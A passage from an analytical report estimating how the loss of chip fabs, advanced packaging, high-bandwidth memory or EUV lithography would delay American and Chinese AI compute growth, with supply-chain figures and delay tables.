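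Rebuilding a fab in Taiwan would take about 20 months at the best peacetime speed, and reaching full output would take another one to two years, for a total of a little under three years at best. A fab elsewhere might take four or five years. Both estimates assume that the builders can work safely and that enough trained people are available. According to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, 87% of TSMC's employees are in Taiwan, and in a war many of them might be unable to leave or to work.

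### From wafer to working cluster

A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge fab. Renesas, whose chips were simpler, expected a similar delay when it restarted mass production in early June 2011, with the first new products due to ship at the end of August (Evertiq, 2011). TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but this is only a rough check on the three-month figure because inventory includes raw materials and finished wafers.

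Packaging and testing the chips and building them into servers then takes perhaps one to three months. Installation adds between a few weeks and three months, judging by CoreWeave's experience. Going from the start of production to a working cluster therefore takes about five to nine months.

If an attacker destroyed the fab, the wafers inside would be lost, but chips at later stages of production would still reach data centers over the next two to six months. If those deliveries lasted four months and the country's compute stock was doubling every nine months, the stock would grow by 36% before the shortage began.

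The same lag delays recovery. After a rebuilt fab starts its first wafers, developers must wait another five to nine months for working clusters, and the early batches will be small. A fab that was out of production for three years would leave data centers short for at least three years and three months, because its unfinished wafers would be lost too.

### Who else could make the chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated in April 2025 that TSMC made about 90% of the world's AI chips. There seems to be no newer estimate of the same kind, though Wei said in October 2026 that almost all AI companies work with TSMC. More than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan. Losing all of its capacity there would therefore remove about four-fifths of the world's AI chip production, and a larger share of what American developers use, because they don't buy Chinese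 chips.

#### TSMC outside Taiwan

In late 2026, TSMC's first Arizona fab was its only advanced fab in production outside Taiwan. A second Arizona fab should start production in 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but did not give a schedule for all of it. These fabs will become a better backup for those in Taiwan every year.

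TSMC's overseas fabs can't yet replace its Taiwanese ones. TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan first, because production staff have to work closely with the researchers there. An overseas fab cut off from Taiwan could probably keep using its existing process, but might struggle to introduce the next one.

The surviving fabs could make more AI chips by giving up other products, such as phone and laptop chips. High-performance computing, a category that covers AI chips and ordinary processors, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. Dean expected AI chips to use no more than about 40% of TSMC's most advanced wafers by 2027. If they used 40%, and a tenth of TSMC's most advanced capacity survived and switched entirely to AI chips, it could keep AI chip production at a quarter of its old level.

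#### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only non-Chinese companies with processes close to TSMC's. Intel put its most advanced process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Tesla is working with TSMC and Samsung on its next AI chips and plans its own fab project, Terafab, with Intel, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

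A company that already has a version of its chip for Samsung's process could order more of those chips fairly quickly. Most others would need over a year to switch, because chip designs are specific to one manufacturer's process. Engineers would have to redo much of the layout, produce test chips and fix any errors they found. Terafab would not help in the short run, because its backers and TSMC were still discussing how to work together in October 2026.

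Even a suitable fab can replace lost production only if it has free capacity. After its 2021 fire, Renesas said other fabs could in principle make about two-thirds of the affected products, but couldn't take them all on at once because of a global chip shortage. It later arranged more substitute production than it had expected. The market for advanced chips is tight now too. TSMC ran its fabs at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and still couldn't meet demand. Dean thought it very unlikely that a lack of wafers would hold back AI before 2028, but in April 2026 an analyst on TSMC's earnings call said customers considered wafers their biggest constraint.

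#### Older processes and older chips

Developers could also use chips from older production lines, where more manufacturers compete. TSMC already converts some 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and shifts work between generations. But older processes produce slower chips. Dean estimated that Nvidia's move from a 4-nanometer process to a 3-nanometer one would make its chips 1.7 times as fast, not counting gains from size and other changes. Going back one generation would therefore make chips about 40% slower. Getting the same compute would also take more electricity and buildings, which are both scarce.

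Keeping existing chips longer is simpler. If 5% failed each year and a country could not replace them, it would lose about 14% of its stock in three years. That would be a nuisance, but much less serious than losing three years of growth.

The leading labs could also take over chips from other users. Five labs used about 38% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they somehow obtained all the rest, they would have 2.6 times as much, or about a year of normal growth. They could do this only once, and many of the chips would be in the wrong places or belong to other countries.

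### When a fab loss comes too late

Chip production is growing so fast that a single year's output can exceed everything made before it. Dean forecast 60 million H100-equivalents of new AI chips in 2027, compared with a total stock of 40 million at the end of 2026. If that forecast is right, an attacker who stopped production at the start of 2027 could keep more compute from being built than the world already had. By the end of the year, those 60 million H100-equivalents would already exist, and an attack on the fabs would not remove them.

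How much a fab loss delays a project therefore depends on how many more chips the project needs. Suppose the stock of chips would have doubled every nine months without the loss. Deliveries instead continue as planned for four months after the loss, then fall to a tenth of the planned level for three years. The table shows two kinds of recovery. In the faster one, deliveries return at once to the original plan. In the slower one, they restart at the level they had reached when the shortage began and grow at the old rate.

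| Compute needed, compared with the stock on the day of the attack | Planned wait | Delay with fast recovery | Delay with slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than the current stock | None | None | None |
| 1.3 times | 3 months | None | None |
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Twice | 9 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Four times | 18 months | 22 months | 27 months |
| Ten times | 30 months | 14 months | 33 months |

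The fast recovery is very optimistic. Returning to the original plan after three years of lost growth would require delivering 16 times as many chips per month as before the shortage, but rebuilding the destroyed fabs would restore only the old level. The slow recovery is more realistic, unless many of the planned new fabs survived.

The delays in the middle of the table depend heavily on substitutes. If surviving fabs supplied a quarter of planned deliveries instead of a tenth, the delay in doubling the chip stock would fall from 18 months to about nine. Better software would also reduce the effect on AI capability, as long as researchers had enough chips to keep finding improvements.

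An attacker would get the longest delay by acting early, while the rival still lacked most of the chips it needed. But the attacker would then have the weakest evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous. By the time a spy agency could show that a project was months from success, the project might need only the chips already installed and those on their way. In that case, destroying the fabs would not stop the project, though it might limit how widely the rival could use the finished system in later years. The attack would also damage Taiwan's economy and risk war.

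Attacking a fab in retaliation for the theft of a model could also take effect too late. A thief with enough chips to run the model could use it immediately, and would feel the loss of the fab only when it wanted to run more copies or train a successor.

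## Do lithography, packaging and memory matter more than the fabs?

High-bandwidth memory probably matters about as much as the leading-edge fabs, because AI chips already use nearly all of it and new memory plants take years to build. Losing advanced packaging would interrupt chip deliveries a little sooner, but chipmakers could replace packaging plants faster. Existing fabs would keep running after the loss of the only maker of EUV machines, so AI developers might notice nothing for a year or more. After that, the whole chip industry could struggle to grow for many years.

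AI companies could take over much more capacity from other buyers in advanced chip fabs than in packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its most important kind of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Much of the remaining wafer supply went into phones, laptops and networking equipment. If the world had lost half of its advanced fabs that year, AI chip designers could in principle have maintained production by outbidding phone makers for the remaining wafers. Losing half of the world's packaging or HBM capacity would have cut AI chip production by about half, because there were hardly any other buyers to outbid.

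The slack in processors is shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), advanced wafers will become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI takes a larger share of them and Nvidia's next chips move to a 3-nanometer process. The slack would also be too small to make up for losing Taiwan's fabs.

### Lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and glass lenses absorb it, so ASML's EUV machines use extremely smooth mirrors instead. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of these mirrors and of other critical optical parts. ASML's *Strategic report* says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. The report adds that if Zeiss could not produce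 optics for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

ASML and Zeiss are hard to replace because much of their knowledge exists nowhere else. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts from outside, and many of the parts come from a single supplier because they are too specialized for a second one to be economic. ASML worked on High-NA, its newest type of EUV machine, for almost ten years before it delivered one that met the full specification. A new competitor would probably need longer, because ASML started with more EUV experience than anyone else. If ASML and Zeiss still had their engineers and designs, they might restore lost production in a few years, but that is only a guess. ASML gives no estimate, and warns that it might have no alternative production capacity after a major disruption.

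ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them High-NA, up from 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines a year, and was considering another 30% for 2028, to about 110. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's call with investors, reports that this expansion needs no new clean rooms.

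Even so, ASML acknowledged in October that its planned expansion would fall short of demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). If ASML lost a year of production, it would have little spare capacity to make up for it.

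A fab that already has EUV machines can keep printing wafers without ASML as long as the machines work, but they need spare parts and skilled technicians. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading equipment that customers already owned. It has begun to repair more parts close to its customers, and some customers could do more of the servicing themselves. Fabs could probably keep most machines running for a while. Eventually they would run out of parts that nobody else makes and have to strip some machines to repair others.

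They would also lose the upgrades that help fabs increase output without new machines. ASML's latest standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor, and many customers have upgraded older machines to the new standard.

Suppose ASML delivered no EUV machines for three years from the start of 2027. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a total of about 700 EUV machines by 2030. Subtracting the notes' yearly output figures leaves about 275 in service at the end of 2025 and about 340 at the end of 2026. The planned figures in the table use ASML's expansion plans and assume that its output in 2029 would have matched its 2028 output.

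| End of year | Machines as planned | Machines without new deliveries | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 425 | 340 | 20% |
| 2028 | 535 | 340 | 36% |
| 2029 | 645 | 340 | 47% |

The shortfall would reach data centers later than the table suggests, because each machine must be installed and tested, and a wafer then takes five to nine months to become part of a working cluster.

AI developers might also avoid much of the shortfall. If AI was due to use 40% of all EUV capacity in 2029, it could stay on plan by taking 76% of the reduced capacity. Makers of phones, laptops and other products would then get about a fifth of the capacity they had expected. Governments might not allow this, but AI companies could certainly outbid many other buyers.

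In recent years, new EUV machines have contributed less to the growth of AI compute than better chips and a larger share of existing capacity. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while ASML sold only 9% more EUV machines in 2025 than in 2024. But AI can't increase its share forever. Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML's output to become the ultimate limit on AI compute after 2028, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). He estimates that producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines. The 65 machines that ASML can build in 2026 would add about 19 gigawatts to annual production if chipmakers used them only for AI chips. Losing ASML would have little effect on a project due to finish in 2027, but it could matter a great deal if the race were still undecided in the 2030s.

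### Advanced packaging

AI processors and their memory come from different factories. TSMC joins them with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. The processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, which is mounted on a base that connects it to a circuit board.

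TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures come from analysts. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Other forecasts are higher. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites 120,000 to 140,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (September 2026) gives 130,000 and forecasts that TSMC will double that by 2028.

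In July, TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But the shortage was easing, and techsoda expects the gap between supply and demand to fall from about 20% early in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year.

Intel offers a competing process, EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges inside the base. Nvidia and large cloud companies are also looking for capacity at Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. If TSMC lost packaging capacity, Intel, Amkor and UMC could take over some of the work, but a chip designed for CoWoS might need a new package design and months of testing before another company could package it.

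Packaging plants should be quicker to rebuild than fabs. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the circuits in a processor, so TSMC can make it with older types of equipment that more companies supply. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a headline figure of eight months. The strongest evidence is TSMC's own expansion, which will have multiplied its capacity about ninefold in three years if the forecast of 130,000 wafers a month is right.

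Chen also reports market rumors that TSMC will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. That would add about 70,000 wafers a month in one year, more than half of the capacity expected at the end of 2026. If TSMC lost its existing lines, it could replace them with the new equipment. At that pace, it would restore half the lost capacity in about a year and all of it in nearly two.

#### Packaging capacity lost for 15 months

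Suppose deliveries to data centers continue for three months after the loss, and substitutes and early repairs then keep them at a quarter of the planned level for 15 months. If the compute stock would otherwise have doubled every nine months, its first doubling comes about nine months late.

The fabs could keep making processors and store them until packaging resumed. After the 15 months, the stored processors would amount to about twice the compute the country had at the start, provided the fabs kept to their plans and memory makers had stored enough HBM for them. Losing the fabs would leave no such backlog, because the processors would not have been made.

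If deliveries returned to the original plan, the stock would reach ten times its starting level only two months late, and working through the backlog would shorten that delay. If the rebuilt plants restarted at only their old capacity and grew from there, the delay would be about 14 months.

Finished chips in storage would help only briefly. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. If three-quarters of that was AI chips, as Epoch AI's assumptions suggest, those chips equaled about a month of the four big designers' combined production. Some of it was older stock. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips that it probably intended to sell in China.

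Losing packaging plants in Taiwan could also hold up chips from fabs elsewhere. According to AsiaAI.FYI, TSMC may still have to send some of its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The Arizona fab can replace lost Taiwanese production only if somebody can package its chips, so new packaging plants in the United States may be as important to America's resilience as the fabs.

### High-bandwidth memory

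Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin chips, often eight or twelve, and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. The many wires and the short distance to the processor make HBM much faster than ordinary memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

Only three companies supply HBM in large quantities: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. Together they sold about $35 billion of it in 2025, up from $18 billion in 2024. In one quarter in mid-2025, Micron's HBM sales approached $2 billion, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of world sales, which leaves nearly four-fifths for the two South Korean companies.

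HBM replaced packaging as the main limit on AI chip production during 2025. By May 2026, the three suppliers had sold nearly all the HBM they could make, and Epoch AI reported that month that the shortage would probably last through 2027. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that Micron had no HBM left to sell for 2026. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

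A memory company can convert ordinary production to HBM, but each converted line leaves much less memory for phones and computers because HBM, according to Wallstreetcn, uses about four times as many wafers as ordinary memory. In late 2024, HBM made up 40% of SK Hynix's revenue from DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make HBM. Even the leading supplier therefore had a lot of ordinary production that it could convert in an emergency. The company would need more stacking equipment, and customers would have to test and approve the product.

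New memory plants take longer. The chips in HBM are made in fabs, so construction probably takes about two years, as it does for other fabs, and the company then has to raise output and yield. Memory makers also need more and more EUV machines. Counterpoint Research found that memory makers placed 56% of ASML's new system orders, by value, in the last quarter of 2025. An interruption at ASML would therefore hold back memory as well as processors.

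#### Half of the world's HBM lost for three years

Suppose the loss halves deliveries of AI chips from the fourth month onward. If the compute stock would otherwise double every nine months, it reaches twice its starting size about four months late, four times about seven months late and ten times about eight months late. The delay stays under nine months however long the shortage lasts, because a program that receives half its planned deliveries during exponential growth is at most one doubling time behind.

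Losing both South Korean suppliers would be far worse. If deliveries fell to a fifth of the plan, the first doubling would come almost 12 months late and the fourfold level about 17 months late. These delays are not far from the 18 months and 22 to 27 months in the earlier example of a fab loss.

Chip designers could partly offset a shortage of HBM by using less memory per chip. If Nvidia went back from 288 gigabytes per chip to 141, the same HBM would be enough for twice as many chips. These chips would be less efficient at running very large models, and some work would need more of them than before, so the real saving in memory would be less than half.

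Stockpiles would help more if a company or government had built them up in advance. Nvidia's stock of raw materials in January 2026, which Epoch AI assumes was mostly HBM, equaled only about three weeks of world HBM production. China was more successful at stockpiling in December 2024, shortly before new American export controls restricted its purchases. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month, enough for nearly 900,000 AI chips with eight stacks each.

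China is also trying to make its own HBM. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, has been developing it, and in September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 AI chips would use HBM of its own design. Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines, but this hinders them less in memory than in processors, since older generations of DRAM need little or no EUV. They still have to learn to stack the chips reliably in large numbers, which took the established suppliers years.

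### Which loss would come sooner, and which would last longer?

Losing packaging, HBM or fabs would, within months, reduce the number of AI chips reaching data centers. Losing lithography would make it harder for the chip industry to expand production, and the shortfall would appear only when new fab capacity was due to open. The table ranks the losses by how soon data centers would run short. The replacement times for HBM and EUV are rough estimates.

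| Lost step | What the loss cuts | When data centers would run short | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | AI chips | After 2–4 months | 1–2 years |
| Leading-edge fabs | AI chips | After 2–6 months | 3–5 years |
| HBM | AI chips | After 3–6 months | 3–5 years for new plants, less for converted lines |
| EUV lithography | Growth in chip production, later its upkeep | After a year or more | A few years for ASML and Zeiss, probably more than ten for a newcomer |

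Lithography would matter much sooner if the world had also lost many fabs, because rebuilding them requires EUV machines. If the destroyed fabs had contained 130 machines, for example, ASML would need two years at its 2026 capacity to replace them, even if it supplied no one else. Chipmakers elsewhere would have to give up the machines they had ordered, and governments would have to decide who got them first.

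Most of these suppliers are in neither the United States nor China. ASML is Dutch and Zeiss is German, so an attack on either would hit a member of NATO. South Korea, home of the two largest HBM suppliers, has a defense treaty with the United States. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan.

The United States would have little reason to attack its own allies' factories when it can ask their governments to withhold the products. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, eWeek notes, and export controls block most HBM sales there. China has no such influence over American supplies, but its own chipmakers would suffer if ASML stopped production. Chinese customers still provided 29% of ASML's sales in 2025, mostly by buying older types of lithography machine.

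## Do the American and Chinese programs depend on the same things?

The American and Chinese programs depend only partly on the same things. The United States probably has five to seven times as much AI compute as China, but its new chips and memory come mostly from Taiwan and South Korea. China makes a growing share of its own chips and has plenty of electricity, but because it has much less compute, losing a given number of chips would set it back much further than it would the United States.

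### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share range from about 10% to nearly 25%, largely because they count different things. The 10% figure, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and covers only chips that ended up in China. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gives 75% for the United States and 15% for China, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

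The highest estimate of China's share comes from counting chips instead of compute. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, which would give China 24% of the two countries' total. But many of the chips in China were H20s, a model that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's processing power.

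ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it can find, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
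| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Without the rented chips, the share falls to 9%, so ChinaTalk and Epoch AI roughly agree on how much compute is physically in China. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is within a factor of ten.

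Smuggling could change the estimate of China's share most. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range goes up to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If those chips use about as much power per H100-equivalent as the ones at the largest American site, they total around 1.6 million H100-equivalents. China's share at the end of 2025 would then have been about 15% instead of 10%, before counting any rented chips.

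### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei is the main Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures most of Huawei's current AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so its best process packs about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's.

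For now, though, memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does. About half of the 2026 chips use slower memory, and about a third depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Only 240,000 chips, or 16%, use HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC. Epoch AI expects the stockpile, originally more than ten million stacks, to run out this year.

CXMT is expanding quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, still less than Nvidia makes now.

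Chinese lithography could improve this, but nobody outside China seems to know when. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aimed for volume manufacturing by 2027, whereas Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines until after 2030.

Huawei's chips are also harder to use than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running finished models is easier, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek still served its users mostly on Western chips. For the later DeepSeek V4, however, Huawei demonstrated Ascend support from the day of release, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*.

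DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, at a data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). They would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s and use up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. As long as Chinese labs prefer Nvidia chips for training, losing those chips would slow the development of new models more than losing the same amount of Huawei compute.

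### What the Horinger study found

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI servers. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were inside.

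Cottier and Bye concluded that about 113,000 Ascend chips were running at Horinger, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the compute it provides. Part of the campus was not yet running. If the working part accounts for three-quarters of the power, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.6 kilowatts, compared with about 0.9 at the largest American site. China can run a site this way because it has spare electricity.

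Horinger holds roughly 3% of the AI compute in China, while the largest American site holds about 4% of the AI compute in the United States. Losing one of its largest sites would therefore reduce either country's compute by a similar share.

That could change. CSIS predicts that China will gather its chips into huge clusters so that at least one lab can keep up with the Americans, and argues that such a cluster matters more than the country's total number of chips. If so, a single attack could take out China's only competitive lab, while the United States would still have several labs of similar strength after losing one.

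### Compute abroad

Foreign data centers matter more to China than to the United States. Chips rented abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia, make up 36% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half. The Singaporean company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

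The time signals take to travel between China and the data centers seems unlikely to stop Chinese labs from training large models on these chips, though ChinaTalk doubts they can for that reason. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and a lab in Beijing only has to send instructions and training data. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out in reply to ChinaTalk.

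The United States could cut off much of this compute without attacking anything, by forbidding cloud companies to rent advanced American chips to Chinese customers. Chinese labs could lose a third of their compute within weeks. They might keep renting through intermediaries for a while, but they would find it harder to rent a large cluster in secret.

American companies also build abroad, most visibly in the Gulf. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. With current chips, that is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Losing the Gulf sites would be expensive for their owners but would barely slow American AI.

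### Electricity, grid equipment and minerals

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), relaying a CNN report, contrasts China's surplus of green power with the aging American grid, which data centers already strain. Under its "Eastern data, Western compute" program, Beijing steers data centers towards inland regions with surplus wind and solar power. Chinese projects also face little of the public opposition that slows many American ones. But the article mentions doubts about how useful such remote sites will be.

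An American developer that lost a data center would probably find new chips sooner than a new power connection, whereas a Chinese developer would find power sooner. Recovery times for buildings and power therefore matter more for the United States, and those for chip production matter more for China.

The United States also imports most of its large transformers, from countries such as Mexico and South Korea. China is the world's biggest manufacturer of electrical equipment and could build replacements in its own factories. If both countries lost many transformers at once, American utilities would probably wait longer for replacements, and would have to compete for foreign production with every other country short of transformers.

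Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's industrial scale only together with allies. It already relies on them for power transformers. After an attack, imported replacements would have to come by sea or across a border, but most of the suppliers are in friendly countries.

American chipmakers also depend on Chinese materials. Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026) says that more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) says the United States also relies on China for circuit boards, and warns that it may soon do so for basic chips.

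China can use this dependence as leverage without a military attack. SemiAnalysis reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart shipments of critical materials. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for the American chip industry, but that reserves and alternative suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. Reserves would also give chipmakers time to find those suppliers before production fell.

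### Both sides need Taiwan

The American program depends on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. American purchases of advanced AI products have tripled since 2023, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The fabs that TSMC and Intel are building in Arizona, and Micron's new memory fabs in Idaho, will reduce dependence on Asian factories. But they all need machines from the Netherlands, and for several years they will be too small to replace what Taiwan and South Korea supply.

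China also depends on TSMC. Almost all the chips it imports legally, smuggles in or rents abroad are designed by Nvidia or AMD and made by TSMC. These three sources supply about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTalk's figures. Many Ascend 910C chips, which count as Chinese-made, also contain processors that TSMC made. If China destroyed TSMC's fabs, or provoked someone else into destroying them, its own labs would lose their main source of good chips.

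The attack wouldn't put China ahead, either. The United States probably has about 27 million H100-equivalents in service and could expect another 40 million over the next year at the current growth rate. If deliveries fell to a tenth of that, the United States would still receive four million, more than four times Huawei's output in 2026. China could slow the growth of the gap, but it would need many years to close it.

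The damage would reach far beyond AI. Epoch AI used economic data to trace where chips end up and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate covers the whole economy, including the phones, cars and appliances that Chinese factories make with foreign chips. The Chinese government might accept a setback in AI if the United States suffered a bigger one, but it would also have to accept the closure of many of those factories.

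RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives looked for responses to the loss of Taiwan's chips. They found that there were generally no good short-term options. RAND concludes that the country best able to withstand the loss has the advantage. Epoch AI estimates that this country is the United States, even though its AI industry would suffer more than China's.

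### Which losses would last longest

China's compute grows more slowly than America's, so China needs longer to recover from an equal loss. If Huawei's chips were the only addition in 2026, a stock of two million H100-equivalents would grow by 44% and take 23 months to double. If imports and other Chinese chipmakers together added as much again, the stock would double in about 13 months.

Beijing's plans suggest growth near the slow end. Hart reports a government target of 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). China's total was 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to a government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader. If both figures use the same measure, the target implies growth of 44% a year.

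The table assumes that the chip stock doubles every nine months in the United States and every 18 months in China. It also assumes that China has three million H100-equivalents now and that half of its planned growth depends on TSMC. In the table, a country that loses chip production keeps getting deliveries for four months, then gets only a tenth of its planned deliveries for three years. China still gets half during those three years if it loses only the chips from Taiwan.

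| Loss | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| One million H100-equivalents in service | Two weeks to regain the old stock | 7–8 months to regain it |
| Half of all compute in service | 5 months to regain it | 10–11 months to regain it |
| Taiwanese chip production | Next doubling 18 months late | Next doubling 9 months late |
| Chinese AI chip production, with imports also blocked | No direct effect | Next doubling about 31 months late |

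Losing a million H100-equivalents would be a minor setback for the United States, but it would eliminate a third of China's compute. The loss of Taiwan would delay the American program twice as long as the Chinese one, because China would still have its own chips.

The longest delay in the table comes from losing Chinese chip production while export controls keep foreign chips out, and even three years may be too short an estimate. SMIC and CXMT still rely on foreign machines. The controls that made China build its own chip industry also limit its purchases of chipmaking equipment, so it would struggle to re-equip a destroyed fab.

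Better software would shorten these delays for both countries. China might gain more, since its labs can learn from American models and already have to economize on chips, but it would gain less if the United States were slowed down too.

### How controls and domestic production change the comparison

The United States could still loosen or tighten its limits on chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would help China recover from an attack on its data centers but leave it more dependent on Taiwan. Beijing is currently limiting these sales too. Crawford's *Where Are the Chips Now?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had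 not approved large-scale imports.

Washington has since begun to tighten its rules. Nanos and colleagues describe a new export regulation and expect more legislation, including a bill on remote access to chips. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

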